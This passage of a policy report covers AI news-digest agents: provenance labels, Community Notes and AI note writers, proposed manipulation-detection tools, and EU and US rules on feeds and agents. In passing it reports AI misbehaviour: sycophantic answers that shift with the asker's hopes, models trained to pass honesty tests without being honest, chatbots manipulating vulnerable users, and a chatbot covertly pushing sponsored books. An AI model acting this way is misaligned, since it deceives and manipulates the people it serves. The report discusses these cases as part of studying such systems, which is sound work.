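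The supporting passage should open beside the summary. Google's Daily Brief already lets users see where an item came from, but users given a link to a long article still have to find the right paragraph. With the passage in view, a reader could notice within seconds that "left their homes" had become "lost their homes" in the summary. For photos, the agent should show whether the provenance record passes the checks, fails them or is missing.

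The list of omitted items would help expose the kind of selection bias that Pagan and colleagues found. Few readers would read it every morning, but a researcher or journalist could compare the lists from many digests and find a pattern.

### Whether platforms show the records

Large platforms have promised for years to label AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested them twice. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Some platforms read the C2PA data but did not show it to users, according to Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the standard.

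The results had improved by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. Labelling depended on the tool that made the item, the device used to upload it and the platform.

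Part of the problem is that companies use different metadata to mark content as AI-generated. Meta AI uses a standard IPTC field instead of C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't check that field.

These audits tested labels on AI content. A news digest also needs provenance records for real photos, but an agent looking for signed news photos today would find almost none. In July 2026, a crawl described in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* examined 6,845 images, apparently mostly from news sites, and found Content Credentials on 15 (0.22%). Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own site, and OpenAI had signed six, presumably because its tools had generated or edited them. One record no longer matched its image, and another had an expired certificate.

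Companies that depend on engagement may be reluctant to label AI content. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated. If so, an accurate label reduces the activity a platform can sell to advertisers.

### How labels affect belief

Experiments suggest that people infer more from provenance labels than the labels establish. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested provenance records on 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often made people doubt deceptive media, particularly when a record showed that somebody had combined several images. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media, because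 they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Readers could doubt the flood photo for the same reason if the newspaper's website resized it after signing.

Labels that identify AI text can also make people doubt true claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the same two countries. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

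However, an AI label may do little to protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Telling them that an AI had written the argument did not significantly change how far it moved their opinions. Altay and Gilardi's result may differ because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline about a distant event on trust. A digest contains both, so a general notice that AI wrote it could make people doubt its accurate facts without making its slant less persuasive.

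The evidence on how labels affect unlabelled content is mixed, and comes mainly from studies of warnings about false news, not AI labels. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings. Adding a "verified" label to some true headlines removed this effect. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some headlines had no effect on belief in the others, but that a general warning about misleading information made people less likely to believe true headlines.

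Labels for authentic photos carry the opposite risk. If people get used to a badge on signed photos, they may begin to suspect photos without one. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system. Only 0.22% of the images in the IPTC's crawl had provenance records, so treating a missing record as suspicious would cast doubt on nearly every image.

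### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main rule for AI companies, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, where technically feasible. The rule exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a grace period that has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

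The rules also apply to AI agents that interact with people or generate content, according to European Commission guidance that Uuk summarises. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* add that anyone who uses AI to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose that use, unless a person has reviewed the text or has editorial control. A public news digest with no editor seems to fall under this duty. A private briefing for one person may not count as a publication.

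Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the AI companies that signed the section on marking alongside Anthropic. OpenAI had dropped its plans for a text watermark by 2024, after a survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use it less. A rule for all companies reduces that worry, because users can't avoid watermarks by switching to a competitor. The code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for very short texts, so a single digest item might fall below it.

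Ordinary readers cannot yet check Claude's text watermark. Anthropic offers a free tool for checking the credentials in files, but limits the text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses.

California's rules cover images, video and audio, but not text. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently.

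| Date | Who must act in California | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI companies with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in AI media and offer a free tool to detect them |
| 30 September 2026 | AI companies of any size whose systems the public can use | Meet revised versions of the same duties |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show users that it exists and let them inspect it |
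| 1 January 2028 | Camera makers | Include provenance data by default |

The September change came from SB 1000, a law that took effect as soon as the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that hidden marks must now be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and must work with recognised industry standards. Minor changes such as cropping and resizing don't count as AI alteration, so the flood photo should not count as AI-altered if an agent only shrinks it. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed.

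The platform duties due in January could matter more to readers than the marking rules, since Indicator's audits found that platforms often fail to show existing marks. But even full compliance with these duties would not let readers check a digest. Europe's marking rules would require a mark identifying the flood summary as AI text and California's would require no mark, but neither would require the agent to record that the number came from the council.

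### The privacy objection

A provenance record that helps readers trust a photo can also help somebody find the photographer. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest and sends the film to a human rights organisation. The organisation uses software that supports the standard to remove the identifying details, and the record still passes its checks. This protects the defender only if the organisation removes every detail that could identify them and keeps the original safe.

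Content Credentials don't have to name anyone, and the signature normally belongs to the camera or software, not the person using it. But the time, place and camera model can be enough to identify someone if no one else was there. The World Privacy Forum examines the records as a new source of data that others can store and use, and considers how far opt-in rules and redaction address the privacy risk.

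Voluntary records could also become compulsory in practice. If platforms and agents ranked signed photos higher, witnesses who needed to stay anonymous would have to choose between their safety and their audience. This would favour large newsrooms, which can sign everything, over frightened bystanders, who may have good reason to remove the record from their files. An agent can avoid adding to this pressure by giving credit for a valid record without marking down a photo that has none.

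The objection is weaker against marks that only identify AI content. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. SB 1000 generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information found in a file unless the person concerned agrees, and limits what companies may do with data from people who use the tools.

Claim tracing creates a different privacy problem because it records what the user reads. An agent that saves every page and passage behind its digests builds up a detailed reading history, including what its user read while waiting for a friend's test results. Keeping that history on the user's device would be safer than keeping it on a company's servers. The agent could also delete it after a month, but then nobody could use it to check older digests.

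## Cognitive defences: helping people notice manipulation

A post with perfect provenance can still mislead. Suppose somebody writes, "Three-quarters of the older people who died of flu in our county last winter had had the vaccine. Why is nobody talking about this?" The figure comes from the health department and is correct. In this invented county, 9,000 of the 10,000 people over 65 were vaccinated, and 18 of them died of flu, as did 6 of the 1,000 who were unvaccinated. Vaccinated people made up 18 of the 24 deaths, or 75%, but their death rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for the unvaccinated. The two groups may differ in other ways, so these rates don't prove that the vaccine works, but the post gives no reason to think it fails.

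A cognitive defence leaves such a post in place and tries to help readers see the problem. The best-studied example is Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate short notes that appear beneath posts. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tested versions of it.

### How Community Notes computes agreement

With a simple vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, describe a method that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum:

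predicted rating = general tendency of all raters + this rater's leniency + this note's helpfulness + (this rater's viewpoint × this note's slant)

The software finds the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given. Raters aren't asked about their politics, but those who regularly disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these viewpoints align closely with left and right. The last term accounts for the approval a note gets for taking a side, and the helpfulness score captures the rest. X displays a note only if that score passes a threshold, originally about 0.4.

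Two hypothetical notes on the flu post each have ratings from 90 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1). The general tendency is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |

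Note A's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.2 and a slant of −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Note B has no slant, so its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An early rule that required 84% of ratings to be favourable would have shown Note A and hidden Note B, and the newer method does the reverse. The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a good note that few people have rated stays hidden.

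### Speed, coverage and effect on sharing

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) compared posts that displayed a fact-checking note with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 62%. Users also deleted 17.3% of their posts that displayed notes, compared with 9.8% of the others. The study was not randomised, but the two groups of posts had been spreading in similar ways before the notes appeared.

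The notes come late, though. The median delay was 18.1 hours, while the average post with a note took 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts it would get in its first 36 hours. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that about 80% of a post's engagement has historically come before its note. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining fifth by 62% prevents only about 12% of the total. This may explain why one analysis by Chuai's team found a large effect on spread while another found no effect on engagement with misinformation, both cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025).

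Most Community Notes on X are never displayed. Only about 10% were in Chuai's data, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30% of displayed notes later disappeared. Readers who doubt a post will therefore rarely find a note on it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check in early 2026, and found that only 3.3% had a displayed note.

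### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, though only people rate them. In the first seven months, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of public data by the think tank R Street. Indicator reported that by early May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes.

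The largest AI writer belongs to the team that runs the programme. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's Community Writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June. Community Writer picks posts that users have questioned, searches for sources and drafts several notes. Other models then reject drafts that raters are unlikely to find helpful, and the system deletes a published note if its early ratings are poor. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

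Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also tended to say that the AI notes had more neutral language and better sources.

AI writers are worse at judging whether a post needs a note, which was the most common complaint in R Street's data. For example, one note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed the joke. AI notes also took about as long as human ones to get a verdict (a median of 6.0 hours against 6.3), because they depend on the same volunteer raters. One system writes half the notes, so any blind spot it has will affect much of the programme.

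### Context notes on any page

The research group Forethought proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. A model would read the page a user has open, predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note helpful, and write one. The browser would show it on a small card beside the claim. A note could appear before the post spread, but early readers would be relying on the model's guess about what people will agree on. Readers' reactions would later correct the model's predictions.

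Forethought estimates the cost at one to ten cents per post, which is small for a post with thousands of readers. Getting people to adopt and trust the tool is a harder problem than the cost.

A prototype called CrossNote does part of this by copying notes from X to matching posts on Bluesky. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) started with 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky. Almost half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready, so they could have carried it from the start. But only 72.6% of CrossNote's matches were correct, so more than a quarter of its notes would appear on posts they didn't fit.

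### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

Forethought's second proposal works sentence by sentence, whereas context notes deal with whole posts. Software would split a text into claims, fetch the sources the text cites, and look for problems such as selective quotation, insinuation and loaded language. It would mark minor issues with subtle underlining and use coloured highlights for different types of manipulation, with a one-line explanation for each. Writers could also use it to check their own drafts.

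False alarms are a serious difficulty. Forethought estimates that a person reads about 600 sentences an hour. If 12 of those were manipulative, software that caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of the rest would highlight about 11 sentences correctly and 29 wrongly. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. Checking an hour's reading could also use three million tokens, which would cost from a dollar to hundreds of dollars.

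Older tests show how hard the task is. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, a competition that Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues organised, teams looked for propaganda techniques in news articles. The best system scored about 52 out of 100 for finding the passages, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best score for naming the technique in a given passage was about 62. Today's language models read far better than those systems did, but someone still has to decide what counts as propaganda. Narrower categories are easier. For example, Piccardi's team used a language model to flag posts based on eight defined political attitudes, and moving those posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party.

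### Track records for sources

Forethought also suggests scoring public figures and organisations on the reliability of their past statements. A model would collect these statements and check whether factual claims matched primary sources, predictions came true and promises were kept. A browser widget would display the results by topic and warn readers about unreliable sources.

This would work best for predictions with a clear outcome. Forethought would score vague statements by averaging over their plausible interpretations. People could improve their scores by saying only safe things or deleting their mistakes, so the tool would have to give credit for interesting claims and record deletions.

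Another weakness is that someone who posts only correct but misleading statistics, as in the flu post, would earn an excellent record for factual accuracy, and the widget would make their next misleading statistic more persuasive.

### Testing and using AI systems as checkers

People increasingly get their facts from AI systems, so Forethought wants public tests of the systems' honesty as well as their accuracy. A tester might ask about the flu figures twice, first seeming to hope the vaccine works and then seeming to hope it doesn't. If the substance of the answer changes, the model is sycophantic. Swapping the company or party named in a question can reveal bias in the same way. Another test would extract every claim a careful reader might take from an answer, including implied ones, and check each against sources.

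These tests would mainly help journalists and developers, since few users consult such rankings. Companies may train models to pass a known test without making them more honest, so Forethought suggests varying the methods. Chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings often passed standard sycophancy tests even though they manipulated a few vulnerable users.

Many people already use chatbots as fact-checkers. Wack and Warren cite research by Renault and colleagues, who counted 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). This makes Grok look competent, but it also shows how often experts differ. In Wack and Warren's own sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked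 to a source, so readers usually had no source to check.

The wording of the question matters too. If someone asks whether the flu post is true, the accurate answer is "yes", but it leaves them misled.

### Teaching people the techniques beforehand

Inoculation, or "prebunking", shows people a weak example of a manipulation technique and explains how it works, so they can recognise it later. It doesn't require access to what they read. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In controlled experiments, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. When the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers who answered a test question within about a day did only around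 5% better than people who hadn't seen them.

The effect of inoculation fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) found in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* that the benefit of an online game lasted at least three months when people took repeated tests, but declined substantially within two months when they didn't. The tests probably acted as reminders. In later experiments, the team found that text and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, and that reminders that refreshed people's memory prolonged it.

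Some apparent gains from inoculation games may only reflect greater suspicion. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of these games and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Assistants that watch over the user

Forethought proposes assistants that know their user in a companion set of sketches called "angels-on-the-shoulder". One is a feed meant to show people things they will still be glad to have seen weeks later. It would gather items from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and ask the user a few days later which were worthwhile. Users could ask for something light or something that challenges their views, and the assistant might sometimes suggest doing something else.

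Khambatta's experiment with ideal preferences supports the general idea. But delayed ratings are hard to collect, and people may misremember what did them good. Platforms that depend on advertising may also block a tool that moves attention away from their most engaging posts.

A second assistant, the "guardian angel", would watch for decisions the user might regret. It would look for risky content and signs that the user is rushed or tired, and respond with anything from a faint visual cue to an explicit warning. If it interrupted too often, people would switch it off.

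The table applies these measures to the flu post, with invented wording.

| Measure | What the reader would see | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Context note | "Most older residents had the vaccine. The death rate was 0.2% among them and 0.6% among the rest." | It appears after most people have seen the post |
| Rhetoric highlighting | The final question highlighted, with the comment "Hints at a cover-up without evidence" | It flags the question but misses the statistical trick |
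| Track record | "38 of this author's 40 health claims match official figures" | It adds credibility to a misleading post |
| Tests of AI systems | Nothing on the post, but a published score for the assistant that summarises it | The test never covered misleading statistics |
| Inoculation | Nothing, but the reader may remember to ask how many people had the vaccine | The reader has forgotten the lesson |
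| Guardian angel | Before sharing: "Would you like to see the death rates first?" | The reader has learned to dismiss its questions |

Provenance tracing would lead the reader to the health department's report, which confirms the 75% figure. Tracing would help only if the reader then looked for the number of people vaccinated.

### Objections to protective agents

A manipulator could exploit a guardian's ability to detect when its user is tired or upset. Forethought acknowledges that systems similar to its angels, which it calls "fallen angels", would constrain or manipulate people instead. It suggests keeping personal data on the user's device where possible. This makes the data harder to steal, but whoever updates the software could still misuse it. A stronger reply is that much of the protection needs no personal data. Context notes and highlighted sentences can be the same for every reader,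 so a cautious person could use these without the guardian.

Warnings may also make people more distrustful in general. Wack and Warren cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true information as well as false. They also cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles which found that people were already worse at recognising true news than false news. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Telling people when a doubted claim is correct might reduce this distrust, but X doesn't display notes that say a post is not misleading. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study, and X says it plans to let notes of this kind qualify as helpful.

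People might stop judging for themselves. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans verdicts from an early ChatGPT model. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but people may then check them less often. One remedy is to show evidence instead of a verdict. For example, the note on the flu post gives two death rates without stating a conclusion, so readers still have to think. Nobody knows, though, how years of reading with such help would affect people's judgement.

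Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. Community Notes shares the decision among people who disagree, with good results on at least one contentious subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But a note on the flu post might never appear if one political camp rejected it, and a false claim that both camps believed could pass.

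Rhetoric highlighting and track records have no comparable way of settling disputes. Forethought proposes letting users hide categories of warning and choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. This respects their judgement, but somebody who trusts only opponents of vaccination could set the tool to mark down the health department. Software also cannot tell from wording alone whether a phrase is manipulative. "Why is nobody talking about this?" is an insinuation in the flu post, but a fair question from a nurse with proof that a hospital has hidden deaths.

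## Who may run the agent and what the law requires

A rhetoric checker or a personal digest can only work with posts it can read. Most of those posts are on the servers of a few platforms, which have commercial reasons to keep other companies' software out. If an agent shows people their friends' Instagram posts without the advertisements, Meta loses money, even if users prefer it. People's freedom to run their own agent therefore depends on how the agent can get access to the posts and on what the law lets a platform do to stop it.

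### Four ways in

The most open route is a protocol, a public set of rules that any software can follow to exchange data. Bluesky runs on one called AT Protocol. Each user's posts are stored in a personal repository, and servers called relays collect the public posts into a single stream that anyone can read. Independent feeds such as MySky rely on this openness. Bluesky still hosts most accounts and runs the most important servers, so it could slow or restrict access to them. Other people could then run replacements, and users could move their accounts, but this would take time and money.

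An official interface, or API, is a connection that a platform provides for other companies' software. The platform issues a key, decides which data the key unlocks and sets the price, and it can later revoke the key or change the terms. In January 2023, Twitter banned outside apps that competed with its own. Later that year, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API, and the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, shut the app down after estimating that it would cost $20 million a year to run.

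A browser extension needs no key, because it changes the page after it has reached the user's computer. The researchers who rearranged people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X used extensions. A platform can keep altering its pages until the extension breaks, or it can threaten the developer. In 2021 Facebook threatened Louis Barclay, whose extension Unfollow Everything emptied people's news feeds by unfollowing their friends, groups and pages. It banned him from the site and demanded that he stop. Extensions also can't change what people see in phone apps.

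Finally, an agent can log in as the user and click and scroll on their behalf. It can then see and do whatever the user can, including reading friends' private posts. Platforms can look for clicking patterns that don't seem human, block known agents, suspend the user's account or go to court.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading case about agents that log in is a shopping dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw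 out the order.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The main US hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

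Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the lower court.

The ruling may not protect curating agents that contact the platform from an AI company's servers, such as a briefing agent that runs there overnight. An older case from the same court, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, is closer to that situation. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and the court held it liable because it carried on after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon relied on that case, but the judges found that neither it nor Perplexity's preferred precedents fitted Comet neatly.

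Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. A social network could likewise ban agents in its terms and close the account of anyone who uses one. The threat of losing an account would deter someone whose friends are all on Facebook more than a lawsuit against the agent's maker would.

### Laws that open platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users, and any company a user authorises, continuous access to the data the user has provided or generated. An agent could use this right to build its user model from someone's likes and viewing history, which the participants in Wang's study had to download by hand. But the right doesn't clearly extend to friends' posts, which the agent would need for a feed.

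The act also requires large messaging services such as WhatsApp to connect with competitors that ask. It has no such rule for social networks, although it required the Commission to consider one in a review due by May 2026. Adding the rule would take new legislation.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The ACCESS Act, which senators first introduced in 2019, would require large platforms to open interfaces to competitors and let users appoint another company to manage their accounts, but Congress has not passed it. Utah passed its Digital Choice Act in 2025, and the law is scheduled to take effect in July 2026. It requires social media companies to let the state's residents move their data and connections to another service through open protocols.

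### What EU law already requires of feeds

The EU has the most detailed rules on feeds, but it wrote many of them for social networks and online marketplaces. The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and makes it available to the public. An assistant that answers one person in private doesn't fit that definition.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Does it reach a separate AI assistant? |
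|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Don't design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | No |
| DSA, Article 27 | In force | Explain the main ranking criteria and how users can influence them | No |
| DSA, Article 38 | In force | Offer an option that doesn't use profiling | Only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine |
| Guidelines on protecting minors (2025) | Voluntary | Offer lasting feed resets and feedback that works | No |
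| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Don't use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Don't manipulate consumers through any online interface | Yes |

Under Article 27 of the DSA, a platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must make it easy to switch between them. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires platforms to let people reset their feeds completely. As Trattner points out, the guidelines on minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and the Commission considers these guidelines when it judges whether a platform protects children as the DSA requires.

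Article 38 could apply to some assistants. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. But an option without profiling would mean little for a briefing agent, whose whole purpose is to use information about the person.

A Dutch case shows that enforcing even a simple choice of feed can take a lot of work. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025 under the DSA, and the court ordered Meta to let people switch feeds easily in the place where they read them. It also required the apps to keep a user's choice after they checked their messages or closed the app. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for ignoring it.

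Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026; "From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes months of checking whether Meta obeyed. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta was also testing different versions on different people, so the group often couldn't tell whether it was looking at an experiment, a bug or a breach. By late August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying, though it has appealed to the highest court. This account comes from the side that won the case. Checking whether an assistant had followed a written request would be harder still, because its output differs from person to person and from day to day.

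The Commission has also begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the site's blue check marks misled people about whether X had verified an account. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the act's rules on risks to users.

Liability for illegal posts may put more pressure on platforms than either fine. A service that merely hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about. In the summer of 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an operator can lose this protection if its algorithm decides how posts spread "in the interest of the operator or that of its service". Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Singular*, explains that an operator can lose it without knowing about any particular post. Hof, who writes about open networks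 and is not a lawyer, warns that national courts could read the ruling narrowly or broadly.

A German court has since named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep the protection. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) says he thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds, but that its reasoning about user control could be useful. If other courts agree with the ruling, platforms will have a legal reason to let users choose who ranks the posts they see. The ruling probably matters less for an assistant that writes summaries, since its maker would struggle to argue that it only hosts other people's words.

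### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems of any kind, so it covers both a platform's recommender and a separate assistant. A system breaks its main rule on manipulation only if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
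- somebody therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to sell sponsored books and hide that it was doing so. It would arguably meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because someone buying a book they didn't want is not a significant harm. An agent that steered a patient away from effective treatment could meet all four. Political slant in a digest is harder to judge, because somebody would have to link it to a particular decision and show the resulting harm.

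A second rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't clearly protect someone who is temporarily tired or lonely. Like the first rule, it applies only where significant harm is likely, so neither covers most everyday steering. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

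The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which already applies to AI companies that deal with consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal repeats much of the DSA's wording on manipulative interfaces but extends it to every business with an online interface. ChatGPT's buttons and menus would clearly fall under it. Article 10 also covers how a company operates its interface, which might include what a chatbot writes, but courts would have to decide.

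Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when a company is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information or political opinions. These limits already apply to online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to advertisements in assistants. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

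Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises a network of campaign groups called European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. She reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Since so few people use feed controls, the default setting probably matters more than the option to change it.

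Articles 26 and 27 contain the rules written specifically for agents. Article 26 applies to software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, people would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user has chosen full autonomy. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking for confirmation. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Christoph Busch, a law professor whose research the Commission drew on, sees the disclosure duty as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

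Article 26 would not apply to a digest agent that only picks stories, because such an agent concludes no contracts. It would apply once the agent bought a subscription or paid to read a story. A newspaper could pay for a better place in a digest from an agent that only picks stories without triggering this duty. The 2005 directive should cover some of these deals, because it already bans advertising disguised as editorial content and secret payments for a higher place in product searches.

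Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but leave open whether it protects consumers well enough when they use AI agents.

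### Three demands for user-side agents

Most of these rules restrain the companies that run feeds and agents. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to help people get their own agents, but the rules do little to support this.

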